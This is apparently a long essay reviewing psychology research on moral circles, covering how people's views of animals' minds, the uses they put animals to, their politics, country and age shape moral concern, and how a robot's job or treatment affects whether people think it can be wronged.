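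Prior beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the experiments who expected roast meat began with about the same view of animals as those who expected apples, then lowered it within the hour. The drop was only about a quarter of a point on a 7-point scale. A shift that small is unlikely to turn a vegetarian into a meat eater, and prior beliefs may well explain more of what people eat. Bastian and colleagues think repeated small shifts like this could add up to a settled view of farm animals. That is plausible, but a study lasting one afternoon can't show it.

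If people followed only their beliefs about minds, they should eat differently after learning that an animal is cleverer than they had thought. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan examined this with pigs in 2016, and Riley repeated the central comparison in *The Influence of Beliefs About Animal Agency on Moral Judgments* (2021). Some participants read that pigs are more intelligent than dogs. They expected this information to make other people think eating pigs was more wrong, but it made no difference when they answered for themselves.

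The natural interpretation is that people consider intelligence morally relevant until it gives them a reason to change what they eat. But people may also just overestimate how much a fact will influence others. Or they may care more about pain than intelligence, and Riley found that participants who thought pigs more intelligent were only slightly more likely to think they could suffer. That doesn't explain, however, why participants expected intelligence to matter to everyone else. Riley also tested whether learning about pigs' intelligence led people to excuse eating pork by saying that those who eat it never meant to hurt a pig, and found no evidence that it did.

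Potocka and Bielecki (2023), in *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, drew people's attention to what farm animals feel. Their 471 Polish participants each read one of three texts. The first was about colours, the second about the capacity of cows and pigs to feel pain, fear and hunger, and the third about the animals' anger, joy, pleasure and personalities. Participants then wrote a short social media post about the text.

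Participants next planned a budget for a farm with ten animals. Selling the animals would bring in 23,000 zlotys, and participants decided how much to spend on food, shelter and veterinary care and how much to keep. They knew that the animals needed at least 11,500 zlotys. The most generous plan was to spend 18,000 and keep 5,000. The harshest plan that Potocka and Bielecki counted as ordinary exploitation was to spend 8,000, well below the minimum, and keep 15,000. The researchers treated lower spending as a stronger intention to commit instrumental violence, meaning harm to animals for the sake of a benefit.

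Participants who had read about animals' feelings chose less violent budgets than those who had read about colours. The text about joy and personality raised their view of the animals' inner lives more than the text about pain did, but it did not reduce violence any further. Potocka and Bielecki conclude that awareness of animals' pain, fear and hunger is what restrains people. The texts changed general attitudes, such as whether it is acceptable to raise cattle for food, only indirectly, by raising participants' view of what animals can feel. This may be because choosing better conditions for an imaginary animal is easier than giving up meat.

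The effects were small, and the model explained only 4 per cent of the variation in budgets. Participants who had just written a post about frightened pigs could also guess what result the researchers hoped for. The finding can't show whether belief or appetite usually comes first, because both explanations assume that people find it harder to harm an animal they think can suffer, since denying its mind would otherwise bring no relief.

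### Killing some animals to save others

Animals can also lose protection without anyone changing their view of the animals' minds. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals*, note that British rules on animal research weigh harm to the animals against expected benefits. Under such rules, a mouse's usefulness counts against it, because the rules allow more pain when the expected benefit is greater. A committee could think very highly of the mouse's mind and still approve the trial. By contrast, most Western countries almost completely prohibit research that exposes children to more than minimal risk, even if the expected benefit is large.

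The philosopher Robert Nozick summed up this double standard in 1974 as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", though he did not fully endorse it. Utilitarianism allows harming a few whenever this prevents more harm to others, while Kantian ethics forbids using a person merely as a means, even for a good end. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People* (2020), Caviola, Kahane and colleagues ran ten studies with 4,662 participants to test whether most people think this way.

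Kahane and Caviola describe a study in which 918 people imagined a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers developed a vaccine. To develop it, the researchers would have to infect ten healthy individuals of the same species, who would die. Participants rated doing this from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), with 4 meaning neither. The average rating was 2.85 for humans, 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs, with dogs, squirrels and chimpanzees between pandas and pigs. When asked how many lives saved would justify the ten deaths, 65 per cent said no number would be enough for humans, but only a minority said so for animals.

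Someone who only counted lives would answer 7 for the pigs, since 100 is far more than 10. Participants' answers were closer to the midpoint, so they seem to give even pigs some protection against being used for a good cause. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply the same kind of rule to every being, but less strictly to those they value less.

Pigs had the least protection of the six species, as one would expect if harmful use lowers standing, but they were only 0.52 points from pandas, compared with 2.00 from humans. Chimpanzees also ranked below squirrels, although few people eat either. The vaccine would have helped pigs, not people, so participants had little to gain by thinking badly of the victims. Their readiness to sacrifice animals partly reflected a belief that animals suffer and think less. That readiness persisted when the researchers described animals as having greater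 capacities than some humans, which Caviola and colleagues attribute partly to speciesism.

In this case, low standing seems to allow the harmful use rather than result from it. These studies don't address whether working with laboratory mice then lowers a scientist's opinion of them.

Applying a moral rule more strongly to some animals than to others can have odd results when people choose which meat to eat. Caviola and colleagues point out that a cow yields about 200 times as much meat as a chicken. If a man switches from beef to chicken because he thinks cows matter more, about 200 chickens die instead of one cow for the same amount of meat. If only the deaths count, the switch is an improvement by his own standards only if he thinks a chicken matters less than 1/200 as much as a cow.

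### Dogs, pigs and human supremacy

People differ in how much they think humans are entitled to use animals. Leite, Dhont and Hodson, in *Longitudinal Effects of Human Supremacy Beliefs and Vegetarianism Threat on Moral Exclusion* (2019), surveyed 219 Americans twice, 16 months apart. Respondents chose which of 20 listed animals they felt morally obliged to show concern for. They also rated statements about human supremacy, such as that an animal's life is not equal in value to a human's, and about vegetarianism as a threat to their country's customs.

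Ninety per cent of respondents included dogs in their moral circle, but only 51 per cent included pigs. The gap fits the distinction between harmless and harmful use, since people keep dogs for company but kill pigs for meat. But Americans also know dogs personally and rarely meet pigs, so familiarity could explain much of the gap.

Leite and colleagues surveyed the same people twice, which helps to show whether supremacy beliefs or moral concern came first. Supremacy beliefs in the first survey predicted moral concern in the second, after accounting for each person's initial concern, but earlier concern did not predict later supremacy beliefs. This is better evidence of direction than a single survey could give, although a third influence, such as a change of friends or politics, might have affected both, starting with supremacy beliefs.

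Belief in human supremacy predicted similar reductions in concern for food animals (a standardized coefficient of −0.22), companion animals (−0.25), appealing wild animals such as dolphins (−0.20) and unappealing ones such as snakes (−0.18). If people held this belief mainly to excuse eating meat, it should have reduced concern for food animals more than for pets. Feeling threatened by vegetarianism predicted less concern for food animals (−0.14) but not for pets, as one would expect of people defending their diet. However, it also predicted less concern for dolphins and chimpanzees (−0.18), which Leite and colleagues had not expected and which wanting to keep eating meat does not explain.

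## Why do some people draw a wider circle, and what widens it?

Jaeger and Wilks found that moral concern depends about as much on the person judging as on the being judged. Graham et al. (2017) suggest that most people share the intuitions that they should care more for those close to them and that they should extend their concern as far as they can. People differ in how they balance the two. Researchers have tried to explain these differences by personality, politics, country and age, and some have tried to widen people's circles directly. Telling people that an animal is useful might widen their circles, but it could also teach them to value the animal only for its services.

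### Personality and altruism

Crimston and colleagues report that people with higher scores on the Moral Expansiveness Scale tend to have more empathy, take other people's perspectives more readily and feel more connected to nature. They are also more willing to donate money or a kidney, and they volunteer more. People who attach more importance to group loyalty and purity tend to have lower scores. These are correlations, so empathy may widen the circle, or people who already care about distant beings may have more occasions to feel it.

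People with a wider moral circle sometimes care less about family, but not always. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* compares ordinary people with two kinds of altruist. Extraordinary altruists, who help strangers at unusual cost to themselves, cared about friends and family as much as ordinary people did, and cared more about every other category of human, including villains. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with what they give, also cared more about those other categories but less about friends and family. Both groups cared more than ordinary people about highly sentient animals, but only effective altruists cared more about less sentient ones. Neither group differed from ordinary people in concern for plants or natural environments.

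*People Who Identify with All of Humanity* describes four studies in China in which people who identified more with humanity as a whole made a smaller moral distinction between close and distant people. A smaller distinction alone doesn't show a wider circle, because it could also mean that the person cares less about family.

Crimston and colleagues think that people with narrow moral circles are probably more easily swayed when an animal's needs conflict with their own desires, such as eating it. If so, an animal's usefulness would matter most to the people who grant animals the least moral standing, but this prediction still needs to be tested.

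### Liberals and conservatives

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies of politics and moral concern. In one, with about 14,000 visitors to a research website, more conservative people identified more with their country (a correlation of 0.28) and less with all humanity (−0.34). In another, conservatism had tiny correlations with love of family (0.065) and love of friends (−0.065), accounting for less than half of one per cent of the variation in each.

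Waytz and colleagues also tested whether the difference goes beyond policy disagreements. They showed people pairs of boxes with moving dots and asked which box they liked better. Conservatives were somewhat more likely to prefer dots that kept a fixed shape over dots that moved about freely (a correlation of 0.20 in the larger study). This suggests a broader taste for tight structures, although preferring a fixed shape is very different from neglecting foreigners.

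In one study, 131 Americans divided 100 "moral units" among 16 groups, from their immediate family to all things in existence. More conservative participants tended to give more units to humans rather than nonhumans (a correlation of 0.32). The fixed total makes this result hard to interpret. Suppose Ruth and Dev care equally about people, but Dev cares just as much about animals and Ruth doesn't care about animals at all. Ruth will give all 100 units to people and Dev will give only 50 to people, so Dev will appear to care about people half as much as Ruth.

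Waytz and colleagues therefore let another 263 Americans hand out as many units as they liked. The correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell to 0.14. Politics had no detectable relationship with the total number of units, and the researchers took this to mean that liberals and conservatives have equal concern but distribute it differently. This is poor evidence of equal concern, because the totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³ and a few answers that large can hide any pattern in the rest.

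The 131 participants also clicked on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle, and Waytz and colleagues plotted the clicks as two heatmaps. A click on an outer ring marks how far someone's concern reaches, and she may still care most about the people in the middle. The heatmaps therefore can't support the claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) describes how right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used the images to make that claim.

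*Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), by Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues, tested the claim in a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four earlier online samples with 3,201 people, and a new sample of 899. When participants rated each being separately, liberals showed more concern for distant beings and no less for those close to them. The most conservative people in the national sample showed no clear difference in concern for close and distant people, but this result did not recur in the new sample. When participants had to divide 100 points, liberals gave more to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends, who still came first. Law told Dolan that politics often explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in concern for distant beings.

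### Differences between countries

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, gave the Moral Expansiveness Scale to 6,665 people, mostly students, at universities in 36 countries. The average score was 45.93 out of 90, and country accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. The standard deviation was 13.20 points, so a typical country's average was only about 2.6 points from the overall one. Two students in Peru would usually differ by far more than the average student in Peru differs from the average student in Poland. The samples may understate national differences, because university students are probably more alike across countries than older people are.

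Students who trusted other people more had slightly wider circles than less trusting students in the same country. Students who saw a larger gap between rich and poor had slightly narrower circles, but a country's actual income inequality made no detectable difference. Kirkland and colleagues propose that perceived inequality reduces trust and that lower trust narrows the circle, though they acknowledge that people with wide circles may find it easier to trust others.

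Kirkland and colleagues' data don't show that more trusting countries have wider moral circles, although the researchers describe the link with trust in their discussion as holding both within and between countries. The estimate for differences between countries was only 0.25 points, with a confidence interval from −0.70 to 1.20.

### Children and the two boats

If people learn to rank humans far above animals, young children should do it less than adults. In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats whose passengers couldn't swim. Participants could save one boat or say they couldn't decide.

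| Choice | Who chose | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human or one dog | Children | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| | Adults | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| One human or one pig | Children | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| | Adults | 93% | 3% | 4% |

With 100 dogs in one boat and one human in the other, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs and 61 per cent of the adults saved the human. Wilks and colleagues' summary that "almost all" adults chose the human is therefore too strong, but the difference between the age groups is very large. The difference remained after the researchers excluded those who seemed to pick the larger group every time, so a liking for big numbers alone doesn't explain it. In a smaller study, participants said what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do, and the results were similar, so the children were probably not just naming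 their favourites.

Children and adults had similar opinions of how clever humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so differences in perceived mind can't explain why the adults put humans so much further ahead than the children did. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people absorb the belief that humans are morally special as they grow up, perhaps when they discover how many ways people use animals. Usefulness would then play an indirect role, because children may learn how much an animal is supposed to matter as they learn how people use it.

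Children more familiar with dogs were also more inclined to save them over humans. On a scale from −14.96 (always save the dogs) to 14.96 (always save the humans), children who regularly spent time with dogs averaged −2.26, and other children averaged 2.40.

Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, argue that concern also narrows with age in other ways. In one set of studies, children aged 5 to 10 heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen, and said whether a bystander had to help. Young children in all five countries thought strangers had to help as much as parents did. In the United States and Germany, older children thought only parents had to. Older children in India and Japan generally still thought strangers had to help, and in Uganda they were even more likely than younger ones to think so. Because the pattern differs between countries,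 getting older can't be the whole cause of the narrowing.

Marshall and colleagues think children may pick up the norms of the adults around them or come to understand what people give up by helping. A five-year-old who says everybody must help everybody may not have considered how many people need help. Older children also give strangers more of their own stickers than younger children do, so children could become more generous while coming to think that fewer people are obliged to help.

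Whether the moral circle appears to widen or narrow with age can depend on what researchers count. Wilks and colleagues cite *The developmental origins of moral concern* for the finding that children aged 4 to 10 cared about a broader range of beings as they grew older. Marshall and colleagues cite the same research group's work for the finding that younger children put more animals at the centre of the circle, while older children put more people there. These findings can both be true if older children include more kinds of beings in the circle but reserve its centre for humans.

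### When does a pig become food?

McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, looked more directly at whether people learn to sort animals by use. Their 479 participants in England each sorted a set of pictures, including one of a pig, a cow or a chicken, into boxes marked "food", "pet" or "object". They also said how well people should treat various animals and how acceptable it is to eat animals.

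| | Children, about 9 to 11 | Ages 18 to 21 | Ages 29 to 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose "food" for the farm animal, among those who chose "food" or "pet" | 51% | 67% | 80% |
| How well people should treat pigs (1 to 5) | 4.49 | 3.97 | 4.17 |
| How well people should treat dogs (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 4.60 | 4.58 |
| How acceptable it is to eat animals (1 to 6) | 3.35 | 4.21 | 4.06 |

Adults gave pigs less moral standing than children did, and dogs just as much, as one would expect if people learn that pigs are for eating. But the youngest adults rated pigs lowest, although they were less likely than older adults to call a farm animal food.

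The instructions also asked participants to choose "food" if people eat the animal and "pet" if people keep it as a pet. A child who dragged a chicken into the pet box may have been thinking of her grandmother's hens rather than making a moral judgment about chickens.

Among adults of both ages, those who chose "food" scored higher on speciesism (a correlation of 0.25) and thought that people should treat pigs slightly less well (−0.16). McGuire and colleagues found no statistically significant links of this kind among children and conclude that children don't yet connect the category with moral judgments. That conclusion is fair for speciesism, where the children's correlation was −0.04, but not for the treatment of pigs. There the children's correlation was −0.18, about as strong as the adults', and it fell short of significance because there were far fewer children.

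People do seem to learn the categories, but it is less clear that learning them lowers a pig's standing. McGuire and colleagues had planned to include adolescents, since most of the change probably happens in adolescence, but the coronavirus lockdown prevented it. Researchers could learn more by following the same children from age 8 to 16. If learning an animal's use lowers its standing, a child's view of pigs should fall soon after she finds out where bacon comes from, while her view of horses should stay the same. If she is adopting a general belief that humans come first, both should fall. If she is excusing her own meals, as adults seem to when they deny that food animals have minds, her view of pigs should fall mainly if she keeps eating them.

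### Shifting the circle in an experiment

Small changes in a task can change the size of someone's moral circle within minutes. For example, people end up with larger circles when they cross beings off a list than when they choose which ones to include. Laham (2009), in *Expanding the moral circle*, found that the effect carried over into later judgments, with people who had crossed beings off showing more concern for human outgroups. People may leave doubtful cases where the task first put them, but that can't explain the later judgments, which didn't start from a list that included everyone. Perhaps looking for reasons to exclude a being, and failing to find good ones, puts people in a more generous frame of mind.

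Other prompts can also widen the circle, according to Crimston and colleagues. In a 2013 study, Laham found that people asked to think of 3 beings that belong in the moral circle reported larger circles than people asked to think of 15. Presumably those who struggled to reach 15 concluded that not many beings qualify. People also show broader concern after comparing animals with humans than after comparing humans with animals, perhaps because only the first comparison leads them to see human qualities in animals. Reminders of death have the opposite effect and make people draw a sharper line between humans and animals.

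These findings give little reason to think that a shift that carries over to the next questionnaire will last even a few days. Work on empathy is somewhat more encouraging. In an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1997, some students listened to a convicted murderer and imagined his feelings. In a telephone survey a week or two later, they had more favourable attitudes to murderers than students who had listened without trying to imagine his feelings. The effect outlasted the session, although two weeks is not very long and the survey measured attitudes rather than moral standing.

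If crossing out and picking in produce different circles, there may be no fact about which one is the person's real circle in doubtful cases. Someone can be sure that her daughter is a moral patient and that gravel is not, but have no settled view about trout until a psychologist asks her.

### Can an appeal to usefulness widen the circle?

A campaigner who wants to save a bat colony can tell people that bats eat mosquitoes, or that a bat's life matters to the bat. The first argument can appeal to people who don't care about bats. But it may get the bats protected without raising their moral standing, as Opotow's 1994 study suggested.

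It might even lower it. Economists and psychologists use the term "motivation crowding" for when a payment or a price weakens someone's moral reasons for doing something. In a well-known study of Israeli day-care centres, published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that more parents collected their children late after some centres began to fine them for it, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could buy. Parents kept coming late even after the centres dropped the fine. In a Swiss study from 1997, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that about half of the residents they surveyed would accept a nuclear waste repository near their homes, but only about a quarter would when offered compensation.

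It is less certain whether the same happens in conservation. Julian Rode, Erik Gómez-Baggethun and Torsten Krause reviewed the evidence on conservation payments in 2015 and found cases in which money weakened people's own motives and cases in which it strengthened them. A payment can feel like a bribe or like thanks. An argument about usefulness also differs from a payment. Someone who reads in a leaflet that bats are worth money doesn't receive any, so evidence about fines and compensation may not apply to her.

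Researchers can find out by taking the benefit away afterwards. Suppose people in a farming district get one of two leaflets about toads, or none, and rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they support protecting the toads' pond. They then learn that growers have a cheap new slug barrier and no longer need toads, and rate their support again. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Leaflet | Support at first | Support after growers stop needing toads |
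|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| "Toads have lives of their own" | 5 | 5 |
| "Toads save growers money" | 6 | 3 |

A campaign that measured support only once would choose the leaflet about money. In this example, that leaflet eventually leaves the toads worse off than no leaflet would, which would be crowding. If support had fallen from 6 to 4, the leaflet would have given the toads some temporary protection and done no harm. If support had stayed above 4, people who first noticed toads because of the slugs would have come to care about them for other reasons, and only this result would be moral circle expansion.

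A campaigner may reasonably settle for an argument from usefulness if it is the one that will save a pond before a developer drains it. But this creates a problem for animals that have no known use, or whose use requires killing them, because people who have learned to judge animals by their usefulness will judge these the same way.

### Has the circle grown through history?

Crimston and colleagues write that there seems "little doubt" that people's moral boundaries have expanded over time. They point to twentieth-century rights movements and to the hundreds of millions of people who now think it wrong to eat animal products. Kirkland and colleagues cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that violent deaths fell about fivefold when people moved from hunting and gathering to farming, then ten- to fiftyfold in Europe between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century.

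The end of legal slavery and the spread of the vote are strong evidence that the law now grants rights to more people. The figures on violence are weaker evidence of wider moral concern, because people may also kill less when they fear the police. There are no medieval data from surveys such as the Moral Expansiveness Scale, so researchers have to infer attitudes from laws, deaths and books, which may conflict.

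The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people who describe the moral circle as expanding usually count the beings that have entered it and overlook those that have left. Many societies thought they owed something to gods, spirits, sacred animals and dead ancestors, and most people in rich countries now give these little thought. For spirits, this can be explained as a change in factual belief, since someone who stops believing in river spirits hasn't excluded anyone she thinks exists. That explanation works less well for ancestors, who certainly existed. People who stopped tending their great-grandparents' graves changed their minds about what they owe the dead, and it isn't obvious that they were just correcting a factual mistake.

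Farm animals make it harder to say which way the moral circle has moved. Many people now oppose needless cruelty to animals, and Wilks and colleagues note that this was not always the norm. Yet people raise and kill far more animals than a century ago, many in factory farms. Attitudes to animals may have improved while their treatment got worse. In that case, whether the circle has grown or shrunk depends on whether it is defined by what people say they care about or by what they will give something up for.

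Working horses lost most of their usefulness in the same period. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had replaced them. But Americans still seem to care about horses, and many are appalled at the idea of eating one. It appears that usefulness kept horses numerous but that people kept them in the moral circle for other reasons. However, the people who still own horses may be those who were always fondest of them.

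The political scientist Christian Welzel argues that people look beyond their own group once life becomes safer and more prosperous, and Waytz and colleagues think their findings fit his account. But Kirkland and colleagues detected no relationship between how wide students' moral circles were and their country's wealth, prosperity, level of democracy or murder rate. Students are a weak test of Welzel's account, though, because those in poor countries often come from comfortable families.

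Older adults in Wilks and colleagues' studies favored humans over dogs more strongly than younger adults did. This could mean that each generation cares more about animals than the last, or that people care less about animals as they age.

*Moral progress*, a review of recent work, reports that most philosophers accept that moral progress is possible in principle, but mainly dispute whether people can achieve and sustain it. One worry is that evolution equipped humans to care for their own group and not much further. Research on children is some evidence against this, because young children think that strangers must help one another and often can't choose between a person and a dog. But five-year-olds have already spent years hearing adults tell them to share and be kind, so they may have learned their broad concern from adults, who later teach them to narrow it.

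## Does a robot's job change whether people think it can be wronged?

Like Opotow's beetle, robots suit experiments on usefulness because few people have a settled opinion of any particular robot. A researcher can also change a robot's job by rewriting one sentence of its description. Psychologists were doing this several years before ChatGPT, and they found that some jobs make a robot seem more able to feel, while others make no difference.

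### The carer and the shop assistant

Wang and Krumhuber (2018), in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, compared robots that bring in money with robots that keep people company. In their first study, they gave 151 people in London libraries and cafés descriptions of four robots. Everyone read the same descriptions of what the robots could do. One group also read that the robots had commercial jobs, such as helping customers in a shop. A second group read that they had social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company, and a third read nothing about jobs.

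Participants then rated the robots from 0 to 100 on emotion (such as having feelings) and on cognition (such as thinking analytically). In a follow-up, 50 other people rated all three kinds of robot. This time, participants simply read that a robot had great social or economic value.

| Robot | Emotion, first study | Emotion, follow-up | Cognition, first study | Cognition, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
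| Social | 25.9 | 27.3 | 68.3 | 57.2 |
| Economic | 13.5 | 17.1 | 68.5 | 58.0 |
| No stated job | 11.6 | 18.8 | 64.6 | 56.0 |

In the first study, giving a robot a social job roughly doubled how much emotion participants perceived in it, while an economic job made no detectable difference. None of the jobs detectably changed how much cognition they perceived. Even the social robots scored far lower on emotion than on cognition, so most participants evidently didn't think a robot carer has a rich inner life.

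The economic robots may have scored the same as the robots with no stated job because people already assume that any robot exists to make money, in which case the description added no information. Wang and Krumhuber's next study therefore included robots of low value. They showed 172 people photographs of three robots, one with no description, one described as having high predicted value and one described as having low. Half the participants read about economic value and half about social value.

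A robot of high social value scored 36.9 for emotion, against 26.9 for one of low social value. Robots of high and low economic value scored 24.1 and 23.0, a difference that could be due to chance. But low economic value reduced perceived cognition to 51.3, from 60.1 for the robot with no description, presumably because participants took low profitability as a sign of low intelligence.

Wang and Krumhuber attribute these results to the way people infer character from social roles. In earlier research, people thought businesspeople were more capable of thinking than artists but less capable of feeling. On their account, a robot's usefulness matters because people infer from it what abilities the robot needs for its work.

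### Choosing which robot to sacrifice

In Wang and Krumhuber's last study, 110 people imagined that an electromagnetic shock was about to hit a laboratory and that they could move only three of four robots into a shielded room. They rated, from 0 to 7, how willing they were to sacrifice each robot and how much pain and sadness it would feel.

| Robot | Perceived pain and sadness | Willingness to sacrifice it |
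|---|---|---|
| High social value | 3.62 | 2.95 |
| Low social value | 2.43 | 5.56 |
| High economic value | 2.29 | 3.60 |
| Low economic value | 2.35 | 5.45 |

Participants were least willing to sacrifice the robot with high social value, which they also thought would suffer most. Wang and Krumhuber conclude that social value gives a robot rights as a moral patient. But economic value also lowered willingness to sacrifice robots, by 1.85 points compared with 2.61 for social value, without making them seem any more able to suffer. Similarly, in Opotow's 1994 study, students protected a useful beetle whether or not they thought fairness applied to it.

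Perceived feeling may explain the other 0.76 points. People who thought a robot would suffer more were less willing to sacrifice it (r = −0.33), but Wang and Krumhuber didn't test whether perceived suffering mediated the effect of social value. A halo effect is also possible, if participants simply liked the companion robot more.

The two kinds of value also had different beneficiaries in the text, with economic value going to "the corporate world" and social value to "human society". Someone who dislikes big companies could have preferred the companion robot for that reason alone. A robot that lowered poor families' heating bills would be a fairer comparison, because it would save people money without making a company richer.

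### Comparing eleven features at once

A robot's job is one of many features that could affect its moral standing. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) compared eleven features in a conjoint experiment. In it, 1,163 Americans saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each participant saw seven of the eleven features, and a computer randomly set the level of each feature for every being.

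This lets researchers estimate the effect of one feature while the others vary. Suppose participants chose 55 per cent of the companion robots they saw and 45 per cent of the business robots. Because the researchers assigned each robot's job at random, the companions were no more likely than the business robots to have human-like bodies or express emotions. Over thousands of choices, chance differences in the other features even out, and the gap of 10 percentage points is the effect of the job, averaged over everything else that varied. Ladak and colleagues had 30,238 descriptions.

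The table gives their estimates for purpose and for the five strongest features.

| Feature | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | Not at all | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | +17.6 |
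| Human-like body | No body | +15.9 |
| Subject of scientific experiments | Social companionship | −8.2 |
| Works for a business | Social companionship | −9.9 |
| Entertainment | Social companionship | −11.5 |

Purpose was one of the weaker features, and companionship was the only purpose that stood out. The differences between purposes didn't follow usefulness. Most people would probably call a robot that works for a business more useful than one that entertains, but the two differed by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. Robots that work for a business also had no clear advantage over robots that scientists experiment on.

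Cooperation is harder to interpret because it makes a machine more useful to people but also suggests good intentions. Even a being that cooperated "somewhat" gained 9.9 points. Ladak and colleagues favour the explanation based on intentions. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and care about it only to the extent that it seems to mean well. That would fit Piazza and colleagues' finding that animals lost standing when they were disposed to hurt others. A researcher could separate the two explanations by describing two equally useful robots, one that has no choice but to help and another that shows goodwill by helping when it is free to refuse.

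Participants had to choose one being from every pair, so even someone who thinks no machine can be wronged would have given 13 answers. The estimates therefore show how people rank machines against each other, but are weak evidence of whether people think any of them has much moral standing. Some participants may also have been thinking about harm to people, since smashing a lonely man's robot companion is cruel to him even if the robot feels nothing. When Ladak and colleagues asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, they mostly gave reasons about the AIs themselves. This is reassuring, but 20 people is a small sample for checking an experiment with more than a thousand.

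### Benefit, or the feelings that a job implies?

In both sets of experiments, companionship raised a robot's moral standing more than commercial work did. One possible reason is that people value company more than profit. Another is that a companion's work, such as comforting a widow, seems to require feelings in a way that helping shoppers find the right shelf does not.

The conjoint experiment partly separates the two explanations, because the computer varied a being's purpose independently of whether it expressed emotions. Companionship still made a difference on average. But participants saw only seven of the eleven features, so about four in ten of those who saw a being's purpose had no information about its emotions. They could have assumed that companions have them. The others learned only that a being "expresses" emotions, not whether it feels any.

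A better test would compare two robots that both relieve loneliness, where only one has a job that calls for tenderness. The first could run the minibus rota for a pensioners' lunch club, bringing together forty people who would otherwise eat alone. The second could sit with one of those pensioners while she talks about her late husband. If people grant moral standing in return for benefits, they should think it worse to harm the first robot, which helps far more people. They should think it worse to harm the second if they respond instead to the feelings that a job implies.

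The evidence so far favours implied feelings as the explanation. In Wang and Krumhuber's studies, economic value did not detectably raise perceived emotion. In the conjoint experiment, expressing emotions had about twice the effect of being a companion. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports that describing an AI in ways that bring sentience and autonomy to mind also raises moral consideration for AI in general.

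Ratings of real machines show a similar pattern. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) compared how far people see 14 AI systems as moral patients. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, came last, although it does a chore that many people hate. Jennie, a robot puppy for people with dementia, ranked highest of the 14, but still below an ant. Jennie also looks like a puppy, so its job can't fully explain its rank.

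### Helping and hurting a robot

People's view of a robot also depends on what happens to it. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) had 129 Japanese participants read about a relative's housework robot that had broken down. In two versions, the participant either repaired the robot with a screwdriver or only moved it to the next room. In the other two, the relative repaired or moved it while the participant watched.

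Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more able to feel pleasure than those who imagined moving it. They also granted it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, and its perceived capacity for pleasure mediated both effects. In Tanibe and colleagues' explanation, people expect a moral act to have both a doer and a receiver, so someone who has done a kind thing looks for a being that enjoyed it, and the robot is the only candidate.

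Participants seem to have thought better of the housework robot because they cared for it, rather than because the repair made it useful again. If usefulness explained the change, it should not have mattered who did the repair, since the relative gets a working robot either way. But participants who watched the relative repair the robot thought no better of it than those who watched it being moved. With only about 30 people reading each version, the difference between doing the repair and watching it is uncertain, and for moral rights it fell just short of statistical significance.

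If the finding is right, some useful machines may gain moral standing indirectly. People look after machines they depend on, and looking after a machine may lead them to see feelings in it. A farmer who has kept an old tractor running for twenty years might feel bad about scrapping it, while a neighbour who hires a new tractor every spring would not.

Harm can have a similar effect. In 2013, Adrian Ward and colleagues reported that people thought a robot was more able to feel pain after reading that someone had deliberately abused it. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, with 429 and 677 participants, in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024). Everyone read about George, a robot whose keeper either oils its circuits or stabs its sensors with a scalpel. Half of the participants in each group read that George could detect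 and show emotions, and the rest read that it couldn't. The table gives their average agreement, from 1 to 7, that George can feel pain.

| Experiment and robot | Keeper stabs it | Keeper oils it |
|---|---|---|
| First, shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First, shows no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second, shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second, shows no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The stabbing raised perceived pain in every row, but only slightly. Showing emotions mattered more. All the averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants mostly disagreed that George could feel pain.

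They still thought it was wrong to stab the robot, rating it 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, on a scale from 1 ("extremely wrong") to 7 ("extremely right"). In the first experiment, the keeper stabs George out of envy of the man who built it, so participants may have thought that he wronged the builder. The second experiment removes this possibility by making the keeper the builder. But some participants may have condemned him for being the sort of man who enjoys stabbing things, without thinking that he wronged George.

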